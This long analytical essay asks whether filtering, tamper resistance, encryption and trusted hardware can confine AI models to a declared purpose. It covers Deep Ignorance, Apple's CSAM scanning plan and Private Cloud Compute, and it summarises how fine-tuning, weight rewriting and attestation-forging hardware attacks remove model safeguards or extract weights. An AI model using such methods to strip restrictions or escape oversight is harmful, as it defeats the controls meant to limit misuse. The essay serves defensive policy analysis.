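Leaving knowledge out of the training data avoids having to hide it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full text collection and some on the same collection without documents about dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of them and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

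The filtered models did poorly on a public biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They resisted the team's attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

The team found that a filtered model could still use information missing from its training when given a relevant passage with the question. A defence that scrambles the model's internal handling of harmful topics helped, but none of the defences the team tested withstood an attacker who combined supplied passages with fine-tuning. For repurposing, the model's ability to use supplied passages may matter more than its resistance to retraining, because an organisation that wants a model to do a new job usually has the manuals and case files for it.

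In October 2026, a paper attacked the idea that missing knowledge guarantees slow relearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a tiny counterexample. Let the input *X* be either +1 or −1, and let the forbidden task be to report *X*. The model has a single weight, *a*, and answers *aX*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it answers 0 every time and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error on the forbidden task is

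*½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²*

because *X²* is always 1. The slope of this error at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model is now always right. It contained no information about the task, but it was already in a position to learn it at once. What a model knows at release and how fast it can learn are separate matters, and a certificate based on the first can't promise anything about the second.

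Rosati and colleagues then re-examined the filtered biology models. Many different sets of weights produce the same answers, but a model learns faster with some of them than with others. In a short attack of 293 training steps, the filtered model as released reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in a different way made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once one accounts for how such rewrites affect learning speed.

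Their data support a more cautious reading. On questions kept out of the training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54%, still behind the unfiltered model's 60%, though the difference is uncertain with only three runs of each. The retest was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. Still, it shows that part of the apparent resistance came from the form in which the developers released the weights, which an attacker can easily change. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and similar methods can still be useful, but they object to treating missing information as a guarantee.

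The counting argument for PolyProtect had a similar weakness: the mathematics was right, but the attacker needed something slightly different.

### A refusal is not a purpose

Nearly all the language-model experiments test whether a model will help with something harmful or whether it knows a dangerous subject. None gives a model a declared purpose, such as summarising hospital notes, and then measures how hard it is to make the model do anything else. The results are therefore indirect evidence about technical purpose limitation, and there are reasons to expect that limiting a model to a declared purpose would be harder.

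A developer can collect thousands of examples of harmful requests to train a model to refuse them. But restricting a model to summarising hospital notes means forbidding every other use, including those nobody has thought of. Many of these uses need the same abilities as the permitted one. A model that can find signs of illness in a doctor's notes can also find signs of drug use, which an insurer or a police force might want.

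Filtering runs into the same difficulty. In their August 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues find that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and has worked less well for general tendencies such as toxicity and for narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it could separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending computers. A successor's new use will often be at least as closely related to the old one. For example, developers could filter virology out of a model for hospital notes, but the model would still need to be able to read the notes.

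A network that only detects fractures may be easier to restrict, because its developer can leave out almost everything else. The closest evidence for such models comes from published tests of non-transferable learning, where the restrictions failed on simple pictures.

### Does it help to raise the price?

Defenders of this research can reply that any restriction can be removed, but that one is still useful if removing it takes enough work. Casper and colleagues take roughly this position in the August review. They write that anyone can undo the safeguards in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so practical defences can at best make the work onerous.

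Casper and colleagues report that researchers introducing a defence often claim it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best resist several hundred training steps. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, removing its restriction might take an attacker minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of one. It would be a small obstacle for an operator's successor, who inherits the records of everything the system has processed.

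Tse, Galeev and colleagues reach a similar view of the defences in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its own models. They rank data filtering among the most durable protections available, citing studies from 2025, and call tamper resistance one of the central unsolved problems. They do think the largest models have some protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

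That protection depends on who the adversary is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and warn that these groups don't act separately. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it, so the difficulty of removing them no longer deters that user. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

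The timing also favours the attacker. A defender has to choose a level of protection before release and can't strengthen copies that are already in other hands. The attacker sees the finished model, decides how long to train it, and can wait for better methods. Zloczower and colleagues therefore argue that a defender can't win by training longer, since the attacker can always respond. A hospital department with no engineers might give up after an afternoon of failed attempts, while a security ministry that has just taken over the hospital's systems has a much larger budget. The published costs are too low to stop either of them for long.

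Making a restriction harder to remove helps more when people aren't trying to remove it. Function creep often happens when staff adapt a system to the next task without thinking about its limits, and harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. In the TamperBench tests, one defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after this kind of retraining from 0.35 to 0.26, though it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. A restriction that made the model visibly worse at a new task could also warn staff to check whether they had permission, though it wouldn't prevent the use.

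### When an unrestricted model is a download away

Suppose a developer solved tamper resistance and gave a hospital a language model that nobody could repurpose. Whoever later controlled the system could still replace the model with an ordinary one of similar ability. The new model would run on the same machines, read the same patient records and take instructions from the same staff. Technical purpose limitation has to cover the whole system, so restricting one part isn't enough if the operator can replace that part.

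Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the danger of releasing a model. They recommend comparing the model with what is already available, because a release that merely repeats cheap and accessible abilities adds little risk. By the same measure, restricting such a model removes little risk. The restriction is worth the difference between the restricted model and the best substitute the successor can get, minus whatever it takes to break the restriction.

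That difference can be large when the model is unusual, for example because a hospital trained it on decades of its own scans or an agency trained it on files no outsider has seen. A successor who wanted the same skill for another purpose would then have to break the restriction or gather comparable data. Ding and colleagues try to measure this choice through a comparison with a model trained from scratch. But if the successor also inherits the original data, it can train a new model on it, so the restriction protects the skill only if the operator has deleted that data.

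A general model may also be more capable than any available for download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. A restriction on a leading model would have some value until open models caught up, but that is a short time for a system a government expects to use for ten years. In face recognition, by contrast, a police force can get a capable matching model elsewhere, but not the border agency's photographs or access to the cameras at its gates.

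## Can cryptography confine a model to one use?

Further training tends to undo a restriction trained into a model's weights, whereas nobody without the key has enough computing power to break a sound encryption scheme. But somebody always has the key, often the operator, and it works regardless of why they use it.

### Locks on the weights

The simplest measure is to encrypt the file that contains the weights. This adds very little overhead even for the largest models, because the machine decrypts the file only once, when it loads the model. A thief who copies the disk gets nothing useful. But an ordinary processor needs unencrypted weights to run the model, so the operator's machine must have the key. The operator can then copy or fine-tune the model at will.

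To make a key-locked network, the developer trains the model, or scrambles its weights, so that it gives accurate answers only to someone who supplies a secret key. The key might be a pattern added to every input or a rule for putting the weights back in order. The lock adds little computation when the model runs, so the model's size isn't an obstacle in principle. But anyone who has the key can use all of the model's capabilities. If the lock comes only from training, fine-tuning might also remove it without the key, as it did with many of the restricted image models.

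### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, which some face recognition systems use to compare encrypted templates, also makes it possible to run a whole neural network on encrypted data. Usually a user encrypts a prompt and sends it to a company's server. The server runs its model on the encrypted prompt and returns an answer that only the user can decrypt. The company can't read the prompt or the answer, but it still has the model's weights in readable form.

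The time needed to run a language model on encrypted prompts has fallen quickly. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reported that Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, took about six minutes to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with more than 27 minutes for an older method. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. BERT-Base, a much smaller and older model, took 15 seconds on one H100 and about 5 seconds on eight.

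Without encryption, the same step takes a small fraction of a second. The model then still has to write its answer one token at a time. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses that stage for Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, and estimates running times from measurements of the separate parts. Encrypted inference may therefore be fast enough for a short, valuable query to a fairly small model, but not for a busy general assistant.

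The usual arrangement would do little to limit how people use a model, even if it were free. It could make enforcement harder, because a company that can't read its customers' prompts can't see what they are doing.

A developer could reverse the arrangement and encrypt the weights. The operator would run a model it couldn't read and ask an outside key holder to decrypt each answer. The key holder could refuse, which would be a real check on the operator and any successor. But seeing an answer would give the key holder little idea why the operator wanted it. The key holder would also need proof that they were decrypting an answer and not part of the model. And if they obtained a copy of the model, they could decrypt all of it.

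Secure multiparty computation, which Janus uses to compare biometrics, has no single key holder. Researchers have run language models this way, but the parties have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret numbers, which makes large models slow. As with Janus, the limit holds only while at least one party would refuse an improper request.

### Restricting the function itself

An ordinary decryption key reveals everything in a record. With functional encryption, someone with a master key can issue a narrower key for one function *f*. Whoever receives that key can use it on an encrypted record *x* to learn *f(x)* and nothing else about *x*. For example, a hospital could store encrypted X-rays and give a clinic a key that reveals only whether each one shows a fracture. A later director with only that key couldn't use the X-rays to estimate patients' ages or look for other diseases.

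For stored data, functional encryption comes closer to technical purpose limitation than the other tools. But whoever has the master key can issue a key for another function. The hospital could prevent this by destroying the master key, but that would also rule out any new use that patients might welcome. In the usual public-key version, anyone can encrypt a new X-ray, so the clinic could run the fracture test on X-rays from anywhere. Efficient schemes exist for simple functions such as weighted sums, and researchers have used them for parts of small networks, but functional encryption for a modern deep network remains theoretical.

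Program obfuscation would protect the model instead of the data. It would turn a program into a version that still works but reveals nothing about its internal workings. A developer could build in a rule, such as accepting only X-rays signed by a particular scanner, and the operator couldn't find the rule to remove it. Attackers defeated the tamper-resistant models by changing the weights directly, which obfuscation would prevent.

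In 2001, cryptographers proved that no method can achieve this ideal for every program. Since 2020 they have known how to build a weaker kind of obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for a useful neural network. Even a perfectly obfuscated model would still answer its permitted questions, and a successor could collect the answers and train an ordinary model on them.

### Data that only one model can read

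Another proposal requires less computation and changes the data instead of the model. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduce non-transferable examples, which are pictures or other data recoded so that only one authorised model can use them. They present the method as a way to enforce purpose limitation after an owner has released data.

The method relies on the fact that some changes to a network's input leave the output of its first layer the same. Suppose the authorised model begins by adding two numbers, and the data are 3 and 5. The owner can add 100 to the first and subtract 100 from the second. The recoded numbers, 103 and −95, still add up to 8. A different model that begins by doubling the second number before adding gets −87 instead of 13.

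A real picture contains many thousands of numbers, so there are many such changes to choose from. If *W* is the first layer, *x* the picture and *δ* the added noise, then

*W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ*

Wang and colleagues use the authorised model's first-layer weights, *W*, to choose noise, *δ*, for which *Wδ* is close to zero. The same noise disrupts other models because their first layers are different.

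The table gives the share of photographs that five image models labelled correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

| Authorised model | Original photographs | Recoded photographs | Other four models on the recoded photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 0–0.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9% | 71.7% | 4.3–12.9% |
| DeiT-B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 0–1.0% |
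| MambaVision-T | 82.4% | 81.0% | 0–5.8% |

A model of the same design but with different weights got no more than 1.2% right. Recoding a picture took about a tenth of a millisecond, while Wang and colleagues found that homomorphic encryption with a common software library would take over 30 minutes. They also tested two models that answer questions about images. The authorised model scored 72.6% on recoded pictures, almost the same as on the originals. The other model's score fell from 78.8% on the originals to 18.3% on recoded pictures.

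Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't encryption. Their proofs concern how far the noise disturbs each model's calculations, and don't show that an attacker can't remove it. In their tests, attackers trained other models on correctly labelled recoded pictures, and these models still did no better than guessing. But the training lasted only three passes through the data, and a real attacker could train for longer.

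The method also has practical problems. The data owner needs access to the authorised model's weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could work with queries alone, but note that attackers might then be able to do the same. Saving the recoded pictures as compressed JPEG files cut the authorised model's accuracy on an easier test from about 99% to 68%. If someone sends a recoded picture to the wrong model, that model may give a wrong answer without warning.

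The method also ties data to a model, which is not always the same as tying it to a purpose. The two are close if the authorised model only detects fractures. But the authorised question-answering model did about as well as before on all six kinds of question in the test, so its operator, or a successor who took over the model, could ask almost anything about a recoded picture.

### The same calculation for aid and for a manhunt

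Where these tools work, they control what someone can calculate, but not the purpose of the calculation. For example, a matcher *f(x, L)* returns yes if the face *x* belongs to anyone on the list *L*. An operator could use it to check newcomers against a list of people registered for food aid and prevent double rations, or to check people at a checkpoint against a list of wanted dissidents and arrest those who match. A proof that the operator learns only *f(x, L)* is equally valid in both cases.

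Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, note the same gap in secure multiparty computation. A protocol can provably meet the formal definition even when the inputs don't suit the intended goal or the parties have chosen a function that reveals too much.

Restricting the function still rules out many uses. Nobody can reconstruct a photograph from a single yes-or-no answer, and a fracture detector can't identify a protester. The restriction is weaker when a second input, such as a list, determines what the answer means. It is weakest for a general language model, because users can prompt it to do almost anything.

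### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would rely on this kind of list to look for known images of child sexual abuse among customers' photographs. According to Apple's FAQ, *Expanded Protections for Children*, the system would check only pictures that people chose to upload to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo library.

The first component was NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a short fingerprint. Unlike a password hash, the fingerprint is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. Apple (2021) tested it on 100 million photographs that were not abuse images and got three false matches. NeuralHash detects copies of particular pictures and does not identify what they show. Apple presented this as a reassurance, but it also means NeuralHash would work just as well with a list of protest photographs.

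Child-safety organisations would supply the fingerprints to look for. In the United States, the supplier would be the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the only non-governmental body there that may legally hold such images. Apple couldn't inspect the originals, so it planned to use a fingerprint only if at least two organisations under different governments had supplied it.

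Each iPhone would carry an encrypted copy of the list. When the owner uploaded a photograph, the phone would compare its fingerprint with the list without learning the result, and attach an encrypted "safety voucher". Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching pictures only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains that the protocol is a threshold version of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count matches below the threshold.

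Apple chose the threshold by assuming that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photograph in a million. Someone with a million photographs would then have one false match on average. If such errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be far below Apple's limit of one in a trillion. The calculation covers only accidental matches, and Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report in *Bugs in our Pockets* that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, anonymous programmers had deliberately made pictures that matched falsely. Apple had planned for false matches by adding a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers, and its staff would look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

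Apple also considered that an organisation might add the wrong pictures to the list, by mistake or because someone forced it to. Human review and the requirement for two governments' organisations were safeguards against this. Apple would also build the list into the operating system and give every customer worldwide the same version. It would publish a short number calculated from the whole list, which customers could compare with the number on their own phones. Outside auditors could check that Apple had combined the organisations' lists correctly.

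### Could someone widen the list?

Abelson and thirteen other computer security researchers, including Troncoso, thought these safeguards were inadequate. They wrote that "only policy decisions" prevented the scanning from expanding to other material. A government that wanted to identify dissidents might only need to add pictures of protest figures to the list. Requiring two jurisdictions wouldn't help if they worked together, and the researchers asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list.

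They also doubted that Apple could always enforce its own rules. The company had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned firm, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Apple could lower the threshold or change what its reviewers reported. The researchers cited Green Dam, a filter that China ordered for new computers in 2009, as a precedent. The authorities advertised it as a block on pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them.

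Apple had already replied to the central objection, that governments could force it to add other images. Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features* (2021) quotes the reply: "Apple will refuse any such demands." Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, made a more technical argument, reported in MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). He argued that because the matching took place on the phone, security researchers could inspect the software and notice if Apple expanded its scope.

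Federighi's argument is reasonable for changes to the software. If Apple had started scanning text messages, someone examining the code could well have found out. The argument is much weaker for changes to the list, because the list was encrypted and publishing the original pictures would be illegal. The published number could show that everyone had the same list, and an audit could show that the list came from the right organisations, but neither would reveal what the pictures were. Apple's reviewers would have noticed protest photographs among the matches, which is good protection against a corrupt child-safety organisation but would not help if a government ordered Apple to report those matches.

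*Bugs in our Pockets* opposed scanning on people's devices in general, whereas *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argued that the privacy risk depended on the service and was "likely manageable in the majority of cases". That could be true in a country with independent courts and a company willing to use them, but the safeguard would then depend on institutions that a later government might change.

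More than 90 civil society groups denounced the plan in an open letter, and Apple delayed it, according to CEPA's *Weighing Child Safety and Privacy*. The Stack reports that the delay frustrated child-safety campaigners, who had wanted the company to find these images. Two years later, Apple had abandoned the plan and come to share much of its critics' concern. In a letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative explaining the decision, Apple (2023) warned that a system built to look for one kind of material "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and might lead to demands to search encrypted messages. Since Apple never launched the system, nobody knows whether a government would have succeeded in widening the list.

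### Binding the key to an approved list

A defender of cryptography could reply that Apple's design left too much to Apple. A stricter system could make the key work only with an approved list and the consent of several independent parties. Canetti and colleagues worked out such a redesign in detail.

In their version, NCMEC first publishes a signed commitment to its list, which hides the contents but prevents NCMEC from changing them later. Apple must then give every phone a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone's encrypted list matches the committed one without revealing the contents. Phones reject any other list. A judge holds another key, and Apple can't open the matching pictures until the judge approves. Anyone can check the evidence against a customer, so nobody can invent a match.

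This is much stronger protection against Apple. An employee could no longer add a fingerprint or send a special list to one person's phone. Even if Apple and the judge conspired, they could not use the system to open the photographs of someone below the threshold.

But NCMEC still decides what goes on the list. To remove that discretion, the system would need a function that could tell whether a picture showed child abuse. Canetti and colleagues consider this well beyond current technology, and perhaps beyond what society and the law could settle. An AI classifier might approximate such a function well, but whoever chose its training examples would then decide what counted as abuse.

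Approving every picture on the list would not be enough either. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone could alter a genuine abuse image so that its fingerprint also matched an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a political rival. The organisation approving the image might not notice the alteration.

The redesign also treats the list as fixed, but a real list has to grow as investigators find new images. Each update is another chance to widen its scope. A system could require fresh approval for every update, but the approvers would then have to resist pressure for as long as the system ran.

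### What the proof leaves out

Canetti and colleagues found another problem in Apple's original plan, which they believe nobody had raised in the academic or policy debate. To save space, iCloud stored identical photographs in a way that let Apple recognise them as copies. If two people stored the same listed picture and only one of them passed the threshold, Apple could open that person's copy and then see that the other person had it too, although the plan was supposed to protect anyone below the threshold. This leak could occur even if the proof for the matching protocol was correct, because it came from combining the protocol with the storage system. Such leaks are a good reason for Troncoso and Lueks's definition to apply to the system as a whole.

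Software updates are a larger gap. Canetti and colleagues assume that customers control their phones, but acknowledge that Apple can change the software remotely. A company with that power could read the photographs before they are encrypted and bypass the matching system. However good the cryptography was, customers would therefore have to trust whoever writes and approves the updates.

An aid agency could use similar measures for its face matcher. The key might work only with a committed list of registered people, a photograph signed by a camera at a registration desk, and a second organisation's approval. Someone who seized a desk couldn't load a list of wanted people into the matcher. As with a captured Janus station, they could still find out who had registered until the second organisation stopped cooperating. They could also run their own list through ordinary face recognition software,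 which the binding can't prevent because it protects only the agency's records.

Such a system would still depend on the people who approve names for the list, the makers of the camera that signs the photographs, and anyone who can update the software. The approvers would have to stay independent of the operator, even if someone else took over. They could verify a signature mathematically, but would usually have to take the operator's word for why it wanted the answer.

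General language models make that last problem harder, because they have no fixed list to approve. An approver would have to judge each prompt, and a request to summarise a patient's notes can look the same whether it comes from a surgeon or an insurer. Giving the patient one of the keys would help, since the patient has good reason to ask who wants the summary. But an unconscious patient can't approve anything, so the hospital would need an emergency key, and someone would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

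## Can trusted hardware or hosted access enforce the restriction?

Encrypting a model's weights normally gives a developer no control over an operator whose own machine holds the key. A trusted execution environment, like the one in the fastest version of Janus, can solve this because a program inside it can decrypt and use data that the machine's owner can't read. The developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and answer the operator's requests from there. Either way, the operator can use the model without being able to read its weights.

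### A key for one approved program

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for running a model in protected hardware. The design is meant to stop the company that runs the machines from reading the weights or the users' data, but a developer could also use it to restrict what a model is used for. Suppose the developer of an X-ray model wants a hospital to use it only for detecting fractures. The developer could write a small program that loads the model, accepts only images signed by one of the hospital's scanners, and answers only "fracture" or "no fracture".

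The developer gives the hospital an encrypted copy of the weights and puts the decryption key in a separate key service. When the hospital starts the program, the hardware calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the program and the software underneath it. The program also generates a temporary public-private key pair. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the measurement and the public key.

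The key service checks the signature and looks for the measurement in its list of approved programs. If the program is on the list, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program in the protected area has the matching private key, so only that program can unlock the weights. If a later director removes the scanner check, the measurement changes and the key service won't release the key. The director also can't fine-tune the model without first getting the weights out of the protected area.

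These protections fail if an unencrypted copy of the model survives from training, so the developer has to destroy any such copy or train the model in protected hardware too. People who rely on the program also need to check that it matches the source code they have read. They can do so by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results, provided that the same code always compiles to the same program. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover these as well as the main processor. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor has a protected mode for this.

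The list of approved programs matters most. Access to the weights now depends on the key service's permission rather than on knowing the key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the service's access rules "can technically decrypt" the model. If the hospital's own IT department runs the key service, a successor can simply edit the list to approve a different program. If the developer runs it, only the developer can do this. Running the key service in protected hardware would prevent administrators from reading the key, but somebody would still have to decide which programs the service accepts.

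### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used a related design since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device sends data to the service for "the sole, exclusive purpose of fulfilling the user's inference request". This is very close to Troncoso and Lueks's definition, but it limits Apple's use of the data, not the user's use of the model.

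Suppose someone asks their iPhone to summarise a long document. The phone combines the prompt, the choice of model and some settings into a request. It asks Apple's load balancer for a group of available servers and compares their attested measurements with a public log of Apple's software releases. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running software in the log can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

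Apple's staff can't log in to the server remotely, even in an emergency. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, has no general-purpose logging, and releases only a fixed set of performance figures and error reports. It generates new storage keys every time it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Apple contrasts this with ordinary cloud services, where a new software version may start recording users' data without outsiders being able to tell. In Private Cloud Compute, a new version has to appear in the log before phones will send data to servers running it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the actual software, so a change could be in use for weeks before researchers can examine it.

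*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, praised much of the design but argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and approves each release. In 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of components that could leak users' data now depends on at least two independent vendors. This makes it harder for one hardware maker to deceive users. But Apple "retains complete control" over the software, so a phone will accept any version that Apple approves and logs.

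### Which guarantees failed in 2025 and 2026

Protected hardware is designed to keep its contents secret even if an attacker controls all the other software on the machine. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Academic researchers have defeated all three in laboratory tests.

| Finding | Hardware affected | Access needed | Guarantees that failed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
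| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Secrecy and integrity of memory; Intel's attestation keys | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's protected mode | Physical | Secrecy of keys; attestation | Under $1,000 |
| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host, no physical access | Secrecy of memory; attestation | None reported |
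| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the software | On Intel TDX, secrecy and integrity of memory; attestation | Under $200 |

KU Leuven, whose researchers helped find Battering RAM, says the weakness is in the hardware's architecture and that software can't easily fix it. Intel (2025) acknowledges that Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap could expose the keys that sign SGX attestations. Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail attack extended the problem to newer servers and to Nvidia's graphics processors, whose protection depends on the main processor.

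The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first physical attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, not just the secrecy of its data. The researchers showed two of their results only in TDX's default mode. They also altered the measurement that a protected machine presents to a customer, so an attacker-controlled machine could pass as a trusted one.

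For purpose limitation, a forged attestation is worse than a leak of one user's data. The key service relies on attestation alone to identify the running program, so it would send the decryption key for the weights to any program the attacker substituted. The attacker would then have an ordinary copy of the model, and fixing the flaw later would not recover it.

A flaw in how systems use attestation came to light in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. Attestation checks a server's software but not its location, so a client can verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a different machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process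 WhatsApp users' AI requests.

The makers do repair flaws that attackers can exploit through software. Intel (2026) released updates in August for high-severity flaws in TDX. According to SecurityWeek, AMD had patches for StackWarp available for its server processors from July 2025, six months before researchers disclosed the flaw. Other fixes took longer to reach customers. The Hacker News reports that AMD had fixes for two more flaws, Skyfall and Mior, dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in November and December. Fabricked also requires no physical access. It worked every time and let a malicious cloud host forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

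By contrast, Intel did not plan to list the physical attacks Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it had never offered protection against attackers with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, also because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, offered as an extra layer of defence.

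### When the operator owns the building

Leaving out physical attacks is defensible if a bank rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its data centres and would lose customers if its technicians tampered with the machines. Intel advises anyone relying on its hardware to understand how well the site protects it.

If a hospital or ministry keeps the machine on its own premises, the guards work for the organisation that the restriction is supposed to stop, and they can open the machine at any time. The equipment for these attacks costs less than many laptops. The figures exclude expertise, but a government could hire it. KU Leuven mentions data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and notes that Battering RAM would leave no trace.

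The industry's goal is more ambitious than the hardware makers' guarantees. The Confidential Computing Consortium, quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, wants even a platform's owner to have no "economically or logically viable attack" on the data inside. An attack that needs $200 of equipment may well be viable if the model cost millions to train.

A developer could require the machines to stay in a data centre the operator doesn't control. With Intel's attestation, a platform's owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls, and the key service could refuse all others. This would be a real obstacle for a hospital's new director, but a smaller one for a government with legal power over the data centre. It would fail if someone stole the attestation keys.

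Apple does include sophisticated physical attackers in its threat model. It photographs its servers' components in high resolution before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers reach the data centre. It also prevents the load balancer from steering a particular person's requests to a chosen server. Someone who captured one server would see only a small and unpredictable share of requests.

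Spreading requests across many servers helps protect users' data, because each request goes to only a few of them. It would do much less to protect a model's weights, because every server that runs the model must hold a copy of them, or of a large part of them if several servers share the work. Capturing one server, or one such group, could be enough to take the whole model.

### Chips that enforce rules

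Some researchers want to build usage restrictions into AI chips. Under proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a small security processor would sit next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check each job against a signed set of rules and block any job that broke them. The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules could change after the chip leaves the factory. Advocates mainly have in mind international agreements on large-scale AI development, rather than narrow limits such as restricting a hospital model to detecting fractures.

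The complete system exists only as designs and prototypes, but some of its parts are already in use. Nvidia's H100 can attest to what it is running, and Apple's servers refuse unsigned code. Tamper-resistant enclosures are harder to find in AI hardware. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building physical protection into its silicon, but this appears to apply to a line of reprogrammable chips, not the server processors whose protections researchers defeated.

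A chip could realistically check whether an approved organisation had signed a program, how much computing a job used, or how many other chips were working on it. It could not check whether an image of a face came from a departure gate or a protest, because the arithmetic is the same. There is also no practical way yet to prove what a chip ran without trusting the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model, but makes the model several orders of magnitude slower.

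If the rules can change, someone must sign the changes. At present that is usually the manufacturer, and owners may not notice a change. In June 2026, *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AMD firmware update had silently switched off memory encryption on consumer processors. Four days later, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reported that the company would restore it in July after feedback from users. Memory encryption on a home computer is much simpler than a trusted execution environment, but the case shows how a routine update that the owner had good reason to install can remove a protection.

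The power to sign could be divided. Suppose a new rule needs signatures from *k* of *n* organisations. Any *k* of them can then loosen the rules together, and the number that can block a change by refusing to sign is

*n − k + 1*

If the system requires signatures from three of five organisations, three captured organisations can loosen the rules, and preventing this takes three honest ones. Requiring all five signatures would let a single honest organisation block any loosening, but it would also let a single organisation delay an urgent repair. The makers had to issue several urgent repairs in 2026.

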